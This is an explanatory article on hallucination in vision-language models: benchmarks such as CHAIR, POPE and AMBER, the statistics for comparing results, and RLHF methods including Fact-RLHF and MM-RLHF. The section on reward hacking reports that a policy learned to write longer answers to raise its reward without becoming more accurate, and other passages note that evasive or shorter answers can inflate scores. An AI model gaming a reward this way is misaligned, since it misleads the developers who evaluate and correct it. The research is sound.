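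Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, show that writing more can make an answer worse. In their test, the model sees a shape in one image and has to find its match among four candidates in another. With familiar shapes such as stars, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time. With random squiggles, it was right 57.1% of the time when answering directly and 37.7% when told to think step by step. Squiggles have no names, so the model wrote inaccurate descriptions of them and then reasoned from those. Choosing the candidate whose vectors in the best layer of the language model were most similar to the original shape's gave 86.1% accuracy. The model therefore had much of the information it needed to match the squiggles but did not use it well.

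An earlier study used the same approach on photographs. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) connected several frozen encoders to the same language model and trained only the projector. One task was to find which of four marked points in a second photograph matched a point in the first. Comparing DINOv2's patch vectors gave 81.9% accuracy, but the full model scored 17.0%, which is below chance. On judging which of two objects was closer to the camera, DINOv2's vectors gave 88.7% and the full model scored 65.3%. With a blank image, the full model still scored 59.7%.

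This comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers told the direct method where the points were, while the full model had to find the labels in the picture. The full model's language model also had no training on images. But Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the parts to work together. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem with charts. Probes located every data point correctly from the encoder's vectors, but the models made mistakes when listing the coordinates.

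Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and checked whether the output of six models, including Qwen3-VL, changed. On 83 questions selected because Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed, probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely answer token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the matching tests because the selection guaranteed a low figure for Qwen3-VL, and detecting blur is easier than extracting an answer. A model can also be right to keep its answer, since a blurred dog is often still recognizable as a dog.

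### Where leading models stand

Visual perception remains the main weakness of leading models on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, 316 of them with an image. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row. On the groups that test vision, this score was 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

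Two language models that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% and 72% of them to visual perception. Errors about position, direction or path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the failed cases. The question writers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these shares do not describe everyday use.

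Kelly and colleagues found that raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score much less on vision (66.8% to 69.9%) than on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (55.1% to 97.5%). The models had no tools in this test, so they could not enlarge part of an image, and more reasoning gave them more text but no new visual detail. Long reasoning can also weaken a model's attention to the image, which is a problem for reinforcement learning.

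The benchmark doesn't separate missing from unused information, but repeated tries provide some evidence. Across all categories, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. The image is the same on each try, so mixed results suggest that the model either uses the available evidence unreliably or is guessing. Consistent failure could come from missing information or from a strong language prior, as with the ostrich.

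### What feedback on answers can correct

Training can teach a model to use details that it previously ignored. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,000 pairs of squiggle images, and its accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. The model also improved on mazes, which were not in the training data, from 28.6% to 90.5% at medium difficulty. Comparing the original model's vectors had already given 74.2% on squiggles, so the vectors contained much of the information before training. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, projector and language model separately, fine-tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks.

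Those experiments trained on correct answers. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, instead used 2,000 preference pairs and kept the encoder frozen. Their method is not DPO, but it also learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 5.9% to 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Hallucination can therefore fall substantially with a frozen encoder, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether the model used the image better or left out doubtful objects.

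Missing details set a firm limit. Suppose two photographs produce exactly the same image tokens, and a dog faces left in one and right in the other. If the model answers "left" with probability p, its chance of getting both right in independent tries is

p × (1 − p) ≤ 25%

Training the language model can change p, but it cannot make p differ between the two photographs. Two real photographs rarely produce identical image tokens, so the limit is usually less strict. The version of LLaVA-1.5 with only a summary vector came close to producing identical tokens, and fine-tuning did not raise its score on left/right pairs above chance.

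Feedback can still teach a model to admit doubt when a detail is missing. Kelly and colleagues found that models declined to commit to anything definite in only 4% of their wrong answers. Claude models expressed some doubt in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Without the same count for correct answers, we cannot tell whether the doubt was well placed. Useful doubt requires some internal sign that the model has failed to recognize something. Vo and colleagues found such a sign using probes, which could partly predict recognition failures before the model began to answer. The most informative vectors came from the end of the image tokens.

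Training that pushes a model towards visual details can backfire if it doesn't distinguish missing information from unused information. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, look for words in the preferred answer that the model seems to base on language alone. For each word, they check whether the model still favours the word it would predict from a noisy copy of the image when it is given the clear one. They then train harder on the correct word. In their example, the preferred answer mentions ships that the model had overlooked. The extra training teaches the model to use the image tokens if they contain the ships, but to guess if the encoder missed the ships, and the measure can look the same in both cases.

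Questioning the model is enough to locate some faults. Vo and colleagues ask it whether the image shows a particular moth, for example, and repeat the question with three wrong names. If it accepts only the right name, they count the moth as recognized. If the model then fails a question about the moth's habitat, they ask again with the name included. A correct answer now means the model knew the fact but could not retrieve it from the image, while a wrong answer suggests it lacks the fact.

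For visual details, changing the input is more useful. If a model reads a sign correctly only in an enlarged crop from the original photograph, the letters were probably lost in resizing. Highlighting a region without enlarging it adds no detail, so if the model then answers correctly, it must have already had the information. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used attention-based masking to highlight relevant regions and improved accuracy across the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without training.

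If the detail is missing, the developer has to change what enters the sequence. Training the encoder does not always work. When Li and colleagues unfroze SigLIP's encoder and fine-tuned it on image-caption pairs, it still could not tell left from right. Tong and colleagues had more success by adding a second encoder. Replacing CLIP's vectors with DINOv2's made the model worse at following instructions, but alternating tokens from both encoders improved its answers about visual details without weakening its ability to follow instructions. Using a higher resolution or an enlarged crop is often simpler, and preference training can then teach the model to use the added detail.

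## Measuring visual hallucination before and after training

To find out whether training reduced hallucination, developers run the same test on the model before and after. In some tests, they check the model's open-ended descriptions for things the image doesn't show, and in others they ask it questions with known answers. A model can score better on either kind of test without getting better at reading images, for example by writing less, so a single score is not enough to judge a training run.

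### Counting invented objects

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the oldest measure still in wide use. It relies on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined 80 kinds of object. A program makes the plurals in each caption singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 kinds, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a human-written caption of the same photograph mentions it. Both sources are incomplete, since the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, for example, and caption writers leave out much of what they see.

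CHAIR consists of two rates, which papers often write as CHAIRᵢ and CHAIRₛ:

CHAIR per object = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions

CHAIR per answer = answers that name an absent object / all answers

In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects the caption names is absent, so its hallucination rate is 33% per object and 100% per answer. Another model's caption left out the bench, and both its rates were zero. For the two captions together, the rate is 1/5 = 20% per object and 1/2 = 50% per answer.

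The caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, by 0.87 to 0.54. Models trained with reinforcement learning to raise their CIDEr score often hallucinated more. For one of them, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested preference training with a variant called Object HalBench, which uses 300 COCO photographs and eight prompts that ask for detailed descriptions. ChatGPT extracts the objects named in each answer. The per-answer hallucination rate excludes answers that name none of COCO's 80 object categories.

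Such differences in set-up make it risky to compare CHAIR figures from different papers. The averaging method can also vary. CHAIR pools all object mentions, while the AMBER benchmark computes a rate for each answer and then averages these rates, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). For the two captions above, AMBER's method gives (33% + 0%) / 2 = 17% instead of CHAIR's 20%.

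The wording of the prompt can substantially change the measured hallucination rate. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the share of captions with at least one such object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The second prompt produced captions that were about 40% longer. LLaVA's rate per object was slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt and slightly higher with the second.

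### Answer length and coverage

Some simple arithmetic shows why length has such a large effect on the rate per answer. Suppose that 5% of a model's object mentions are wrong, independently of each other. The chance that an answer with n mentions contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 54% for 15 mentions and 23% for five. If training only taught the model to stop after five objects, the rate per answer would fall by more than half, while each mention would be as unreliable as before. The rate per object may fall too, since errors are more common late in a long answer.

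AMBER therefore measures coverage as well. For 1,004 images, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, had annotators list all the visible objects, including background such as the floor, along with absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its answer and discards any that are not on the benchmark's list of objects. Let M be the set of objects that remain, A the objects annotated as visible and H the likely imagined ones. For each answer,

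CHAIR = 1 − |M ∩ A| / |M|

Cover = |M ∩ A| / |A|

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, and 0 otherwise

Cog = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where the bars mean the number of objects in a set. Suppose annotators had listed eight visible objects in the photograph of the woman, and had put the bench among the likely imagined ones. The caption with the bench would then have a CHAIR of 33%, a Cover of 2/8 = 25%, a Hal of 1 and a Cog of 33%. The other caption would have the same Cover and zero on the rest, so it is clearly the better one.

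Real comparisons are often less clear. On AMBER, GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, invented an object in more of its answers than Qwen-VL did (30.7% against 23.6%). But GPT-4V also covered more of the visible objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a smaller share of its mentions were wrong (4.6% against 5.5%). In Yu and colleagues' results on Object HalBench, their preference-trained model invented objects in 12.2% of its answers and GPT-4V in a similar 13.6%, although GPT-4V generally named about twice as many objects.

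Some papers, such as *PruneHal* (2025), report AMBER's other three metrics without Cover. By contrast, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) adds an F1 score to CHAIR to catch models that merely describe less, and *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports Cover along with the average number of words and tokens.

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) checked how often lower hallucination comes with lower coverage, the share of real objects an answer mentions. They applied six methods that change how a model generates text, without retraining it, to three 7-billion-parameter models. For LLaVA-NeXT, the hallucination rate per answer correlated with coverage at 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Two methods reduced hallucination on CHAIR without lowering coverage, but none reduced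 hallucination while raising coverage. The study did not include preference training, so the pattern may not hold there, but the results are a good reason to check.

CHAIR and AMBER's description test also miss most other kinds of error. Their scores don't change when a model gets a colour or count wrong, or invents an object that is not on the list. When Yu and colleagues' annotators corrected the answers of the model Muffin, only 41% of the corrections concerned objects.

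### Yes/no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, removes the effect of length by asking about one object at a time, as in "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. For the absent objects, the random version of the test uses objects drawn by chance, the popular version uses those most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear in other images alongside the objects in the photograph.

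The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of present objects that got a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the adversarial version, InstructBLIP's percentages imply that it answered "yes" for 1,400 of the 1,500 present objects and 669 of the 1,500 absent ones. Its precision was 1,400/2,069 = 67.7%, its recall 93.3% and its F1 78.5%. The F1 looks respectable even though the model wrongly answered "yes" for 45% of the absent objects.

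A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% on POPE, so the share of "yes" answers should be reported with the score. LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time. This bias also weakens Li and colleagues' evidence that POPE depends less on wording than CHAIR does. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four versions of the question, but a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will score about that much whatever the wording.

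Training against hallucination can bias a model towards answering "no". Sun and colleagues found that their smaller model answered "yes" to 47.1% of POPE's questions before training on human comparisons and 41.8% afterwards, although "yes" is the correct answer to 50% of them. Its F1 fell slightly, from 82.7% to 81.5%.

POPE is a weak test of hallucination in long descriptions. Its yes/no questions name the object, whereas a model writing a description chooses every word itself, partly based on what it has already written. Li and colleagues did find that a model's captions almost never mentioned objects to which it had answered "no", but one of the two models they checked was InstructBLIP, whose captions in their CHAIR test averaged about eight words. Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions, and Yu and colleagues left yes/no tests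 out of their hallucination evaluation for a similar reason.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses yes/no questions to test whether a model's answer changes when the image does. It has 165 original images, including charts, maps and optical illusions, and 181 versions that experts edited so that the correct answers differ. A model may know the answers to some of the 1,129 questions, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, without looking at the image.

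HallusionBench reports accuracy per question, per image (all questions about the image must be right) and per question pair (the question must be right for every version of the image). A model that answers two questions about a chart correctly, but only one of the same two questions about an edited chart, scores 3/4 per question, 1/2 per image and 1/2 per question pair. A model that ignores the image can still do well per question but will do badly per question pair. GPT-4V got 31.4% of the question pairs right in 2023, and every other model tested got less than 16%.

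### Judge models and human annotators

Open questions about attributes, positions or text need a judge that can read the answer. MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 such questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve topics. They chose questions on which an early version of LLaVA hallucinated. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when the bread has no jam. GPT-4 scores answers with a hallucination from 0 to 2 and answers without one from 3 to 6, with more points for more informative answers.

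On this scale, the average score can rise while the model hallucinates as often as before. Training on human comparisons raised the average score of Sun and colleagues' smaller model from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%. For the larger model, the average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. The judge rated the trained models' answers as more informative but no more accurate. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

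The version of GPT-4 used as the judge could not see images. It received the question, the model's answer, a list of object categories in the image and a reference answer written by a person. If a model correctly replies that there is no jam but adds that the bread is on a blue plate, the judge may have nothing to check the plate against. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people on 94% of the answers from two models. However, most of those answers contained hallucinations, so a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed with people on roughly 70% of them.

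Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the annotations were incomplete. They kept its informativeness scores but had people decide which answers contained hallucinations. People found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, while GPT-4 had found them in 57% in Sun and colleagues' evaluation. For the original LLaVA, people found hallucinations in fewer answers than GPT-4 had. These differences may arise partly because each group generated its own answers. But incomplete annotations could also cause GPT-4 both to miss hallucinations and to flag correct answers.

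Judge models can also be inconsistent. Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify answers on HallusionBench and found that its verdicts varied between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. They therefore averaged three runs. Many newer judges take the image as input, but they may misread it in the same way as the model they are judging.

### How large a gap has to be

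Human checking is expensive, so the samples are small. For MHumanEval, Yu and colleagues had annotators mark every hallucinated passage in 146 answers, 50 to prompts from Object HalBench and 96 to questions from MMHal-Bench. With their full training method, 55.5% of answers contained hallucinations, compared with 57.5% for a version using ordinary DPO. The difference, which they present as an advantage of their method, is about three answers (81 versus 84).

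The standard error of a share p measured on n answers is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.555 × 0.445 / 146) = 4.1 percentage points

so the true rate behind the 55.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 64%. For the difference between two such rates, the standard error is about 5.8 points. If the samples were independent, a gap would have to reach about 11 points, or 17 answers, before we could rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence.

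Both models answered the same prompts, so a more sensitive test can compare only the prompts where one model hallucinated and the other did not. In the most favourable case, there were three such prompts, and the same model avoided hallucinating on all of them. Three tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in four, so even this result would be weak evidence of a difference. On MMHal-Bench alone, the full method was ahead by two answers, but this adds little because those 96 questions are also part of MHumanEval.

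The gap between the trained model and the original is much larger. Muffin, the original model, hallucinated in 109 of the 146 answers (74.7%), 28 more than after training. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Which tests still separate current models

POPE scores are close to their ceiling. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that InternVL3-8B, an open model from 2025, scored 90.3 on POPE but only 49.8 on HallusionBench. Randomly discarding two thirds of its image tokens before the language model lowered the POPE score only to 88.6, but lowered the HallusionBench score to 37.3. Since removing most of the image tokens hardly changes the POPE score, a modest improvement in how the model uses them is unlikely to show up there.

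Some of the remaining errors on POPE are mistakes in COCO's labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) therefore uses RePOPE, a 2025 revision that corrects wrong labels and removes ambiguous cases. AMBER's CHAIR score is also low for current models. It was 5.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B before the preference training described in the previous section.

No newer test has replaced these benchmarks, and papers from late 2026 still report CHAIR, POPE and AMBER. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniHall, an attempt at a broader test, because the older ones were becoming too easy for models. Its 2,170 questions also cover false claims about the world and failures such as agreeing with a misleading user. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for two open models.

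| Type of question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Attributes | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| Relations between objects | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 88.0 | 98.0 |
| All questions | 29.8 | 32.7 |

Hallucinations about whether an object exists, which POPE tests, have the lowest rates of the four types. The newer model hallucinated more in every row, although it scores higher on general benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2, which hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They also used software to make the test harder by rewriting the questions and altering the images, which raised the rates further.

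Answer length also affects UniHall's simplest score, which counts each answer as either hallucinated or not. Gemini models scored worse than GPT models on this measure, partly because they wrote more. When Zhou and colleagues split the answers into single claims and measured the share that were false or unsupported, most of the difference disappeared.

The strongest models need even harder tests. For example, Kelly and colleagues used a strict score for consistent answers in *Humanity's First Exam* and found large differences between leading models on vision.

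### A minimal protocol

A developer can check most of these problems with six steps.

1. Keep the images, prompts, decoding settings and token limit the same before and after training. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, always uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows 512 new tokens. A lower limit could cut answers short and make CHAIR look better.
2. Record the average length of the answers. If they became shorter, cut the original model's answers to the new length and score them again, to see how much of the improvement shortening alone would have produced.
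3. Report coverage next to the hallucination rate, using AMBER's Cover or the share of COCO objects mentioned. The result is most convincing if hallucination falls while coverage holds steady or rises.
4. Run a test of general ability and look at its categories separately. Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, whose makers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. One method gained 7.2 points on coarse perception with InstructBLIP but lost 4.4 on mathematics, which an average would partly hide.
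5. Have people check a random sample of answers for every kind of error, without telling them which model wrote which answer. With 400 answers per model and error rates near 50%, a gap of less than about seven points could be chance, though comparing answers to the same prompts can narrow this.
6. Repeat the test with the image removed, before and after training. On POPE's random version, a model could beat guessing without the image by saying "yes" to common objects such as people and chairs. If the score without the image rises as much as the score with it, the model has probably learned to guess better from the text. When asked to describe a missing image, it should reply that there is none.

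## Ranking answers and training against a reward model

LLaVA-RLHF was the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sun and colleagues built it in 2023 and released the data, code and weights.

They started from LLaVA-SFT+, a model fine-tuned on 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations and 122,000 examples that they converted from human-annotated datasets. They kept another 10,000 conversations for comparisons and 50,000 for reinforcement learning.

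### Collecting comparisons

For each of the 10,000 conversations, the fine-tuned model generated new versions of the last answer at a temperature of 0.7, which adds enough randomness to make them differ. Then 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had passed a five-question test, compared the answers in pairs.

The instruction put honesty before helpfulness. Workers had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, however helpful the other was. Helpfulness was supposed to decide only between two answers without hallucinations. But on the form, workers chose which answer had fewer hallucinations and, after a tie, which was "more helpful or less incorrect", so helpfulness could also decide between two answers with equal hallucinations.

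The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or $5,000 including trial runs. Half the workers supplied 278 or fewer annotations each, while the most active supplied 4,006, more than a quarter of the total, so the reward model was trained to a large extent on one person's judgement.

### Training the reward model

The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA and starts from the fine-tuned model's weights. A linear layer turns the vector at its last position into a single number, the reward for the whole answer, rather than the usual probabilities for the next token. The last position suits this because it is the only one that can use the image, the question and every word of the answer.

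For one comparison, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(v, x, y₁) − r(v, x, y₀))

where v is the image, x the question, y₁ the answer that the worker preferred, y₀ the other answer and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the reward model gives the worker's choice a probability of σ(1) = 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss 1.31.

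The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a reward of 0.8 can therefore belong to a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another.

Sun and colleagues trained the reward model for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, then tested it on 500 held-out comparisons. The model chose the same answer as the worker in 65% of them, while workers agreed with each other 69% of the time.

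It is tempting to read 69% as a ceiling and conclude that the reward model was almost as good as it could be. The four-point gap is indeed about the margin of error for 500 comparisons. But the workers' labels contain mistakes too. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each worker finds it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two workers then agree with probability

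q² + (1 − q)² = 0.69

which gives q = 81%. A perfect reward model would match 81% of the labels, and one that matches 65% finds the better answer about 74% of the time. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that about one verdict in four was wrong. The next stage relies on this judge to score more than a quarter of a million answers.

### Training the policy with PPO

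The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and training minimizes

L(π) = −E[r(v, x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref the frozen reference model, and E the average over the training questions and the answers that the policy writes to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | v, x) − log π_ref(y | v, x)]

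The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, and Sun and colleagues used 0.1. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the difference in logarithms is 6.9, so the penalty lowers the reward by 0.69 points. In practice, the software applies the penalty token by token. The penalty is important because the reward model learned only from answers that the starting model had written, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like those.

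Each PPO step begins with the policy writing answers to a batch of questions, which the reward model then scores. A value model, which starts as a copy of the reward model, predicts at every token how well the answer will do. The advantage A is the actual result minus this prediction, so it is positive when an answer turns out better than expected. PPO then adjusts the probability of each token by maximizing

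min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 10% brings no further gain once it passes 12%. One lucky score therefore cannot change the model much.

Sun and colleagues ran about 500 of these steps. They added 12,000 multiple-choice and 10,000 yes/no questions to the 50,000 conversations. They used only the first question of each conversation, because the earlier answers in a longer exchange might already contain hallucinations. The method needs four models at once (policy, reference, reward and value), so the group used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, to fit them on one GPU.

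### Reward hacking and factual augmentation

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. With the plain version of this procedure, the policy learned to write longer answers, which received higher rewards but did not reduce hallucination. The reward model was too weak to catch many of the false statements. Sun and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fine-tuned model used to initialize it, which was already poor at recognizing what images showed. The policy started from a model of the same kind, so the two probably miss many of the same details.

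Developers of text-only models had dealt with reward hacking by repeatedly collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, so their method, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model more information instead. For photographs from COCO, the reward model also receives five human-written captions, both when it is trained and when it scores answers. For one set of multiple-choice questions, it receives written explanations of the correct answer. The policy receives neither the captions nor the explanations. In their example, the policy guesses that an unclear sign advertises American fast food, while the caption mentions Javier's Tacos and Mexican fast food, and the answer gets a reward of zero. The reward model can catch this error by comparing the answer with the caption, without having to read the sign in the picture.

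Fact-RLHF also adds two terms that need no learned judgement. On questions with a known answer, a correct reply earns 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one earns nothing. Sun and colleagues call this a correctness penalty, although it works as a bonus. It gives the policy no reason to admit doubt, since a guess costs nothing and is sometimes right. The length term is

c × (number of tokens / 896)

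with c = −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions. For complex reasoning questions c is +2.5, so longer answers earn slightly more. In a detailed description, 45 extra tokens cost 2 points, as much as a correct reply earns elsewhere.

The right length term depends on how the policy exploits the reward. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly on mathematics and found the opposite problem, with answers becoming shorter and often incomplete. They sample several answers to each question and penalize a wrong answer if it is shorter than the shortest correct one. The penalty grows with the shortfall, up to a fixed maximum. If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong answer of 40 tokens is penalized for being 80 tokens short, while a wrong answer of 150 tokens gets no length penalty.

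Sun and colleagues compared the versions of their method on a policy with 7 billion weights. In the table, the LLaVA-Bench score is GPT-4's rating of the policy's answers relative to answers from a text-only GPT-4, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 86.3 | 52.1 | 1.8 |
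| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 50.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 48.9 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 51.4 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model gained seven points on LLaVA-Bench but did not improve on MMHal-Bench, and general ability fell. Judged by LLaVA-Bench alone, the training would have looked successful. Fact-RLHF was the only version to improve on MMHal-Bench, although that gain came from more informative answers, as the previous section explained. Because the comparison adds the captions and the extra terms together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

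In a blind comparison of 96 pairs of answers, three evaluators preferred the larger LLaVA-RLHF model 49 times and its supervised predecessor 11 times, with 36 ties. The smaller model won 35 to 20, with 41 ties. These results are good evidence that the method made the answers more helpful, but there is much less evidence that it made them more faithful to the image.

Only the training images need captions, not the pictures that users later upload. COCO provides five per photograph, but a collection of receipts or screenshots usually has none, so someone would have to write them or trust a model to do it. Short captions also leave out most of the background, so the policy can still invent background details without being detected. A ranking also applies to the whole answer and doesn't mark which words were wrong. RLHF-V addresses this by having people correct the answers.

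### MM-RLHF and written critiques

The 2025 project MM-RLHF put far more work into its labels. Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 questions from a pool of ten million and had several strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer them. Annotators scored each answer for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, noted their reasons, and then ranked the answers. Questions that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes each on average, so the 9,575 such questions about images took about 1,300 hours. Ranking four answers gives up to six pairs, which is how 30,000 questions produced 120,000 pairs.

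Ties would normally be useless for training, so if all the answers were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they put a deliberate error into one. Zhang and colleagues also explain why they did not leave the labelling to a model. In one example, a geometry question asks for the length of a side without giving enough information to calculate it. GPT-4o gave the top rank to an answer that calculated a length anyway, while the human annotator pointed out that the question could not be answered.

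An ordinary reward model is trained only on the annotators' rankings, not their reasons. The MM-RLHF reward model writes a critique of the answer, then uses it to score the answer. The annotators' notes were too brief to serve as training examples, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions to add nothing of substance. The reward model learned to write critiques by imitating the expanded notes. It learned to score with the same pairwise loss as LLaVA-RLHF, but with the critique as an additional input. This critique comes from the annotators during training, but in use the reward model uses its own.

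On a test of 170 pairs from the same dataset, a version without critiques chose the better answer 75% of the time. Training on the original notes raised this to 79%, and training on the expanded notes raised it to 85%. When the researchers supplied the annotators' critiques at test time, accuracy reached 93%. This difference suggests that the reward model has more trouble finding errors than turning a critique into a score, though some of the gain is expected because human critiques often reveal the verdict. Averaging the scores from several critiques made the results worse because occasional inaccurate critiques distorted the average.

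Zhang and colleagues used a variant of DPO, rather than PPO, to train three models on the pairs. The variant gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap between the two rewards. The table shows hallucination results before and after training.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination (MMHal-Bench) | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 3.02 → 3.10 | 55.2% → 55.4% | 38.7% → 37.0% |
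| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 3.33 → 3.42 | 49.0% → 46.3% | 42.7% → 42.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.22 → 4.08 | 38.5% → 38.5% | 44.0% → 41.7% |

The largest model shows the same pattern as LLaVA-RLHF. Its average score rose by 0.86 points, while 37 of the 96 answers contained a hallucination both before and after. The 2.3-point drop in the last column would be seven descriptions out of 300, which could easily be chance. The model's other abilities improved much more. Its win rate in a conversation test rose from 15.2% to 37.2%, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The annotators ranked answers on all three criteria together, so an answer with a small visual error could still rank higher by being more helpful.

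### Reward models and their benchmarks in 2026

Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it favours the answer people preferred. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), the three main benchmarks for images are VL-RewardBench with 1,247 pairs, Multimodal RewardBench with 4,711 pairs, and the MM-RLHF set with 170 pairs. VL-RewardBench has a separate part on hallucination. The figures below come from *Learning What Matters* (2026), except those for R1-Reward and Proxy-GRM, which come from *MSRL* (2026) and *Rationale Matters* (2026).

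| Judge | Hallucination part (%) | All of VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8 | 73.0 |
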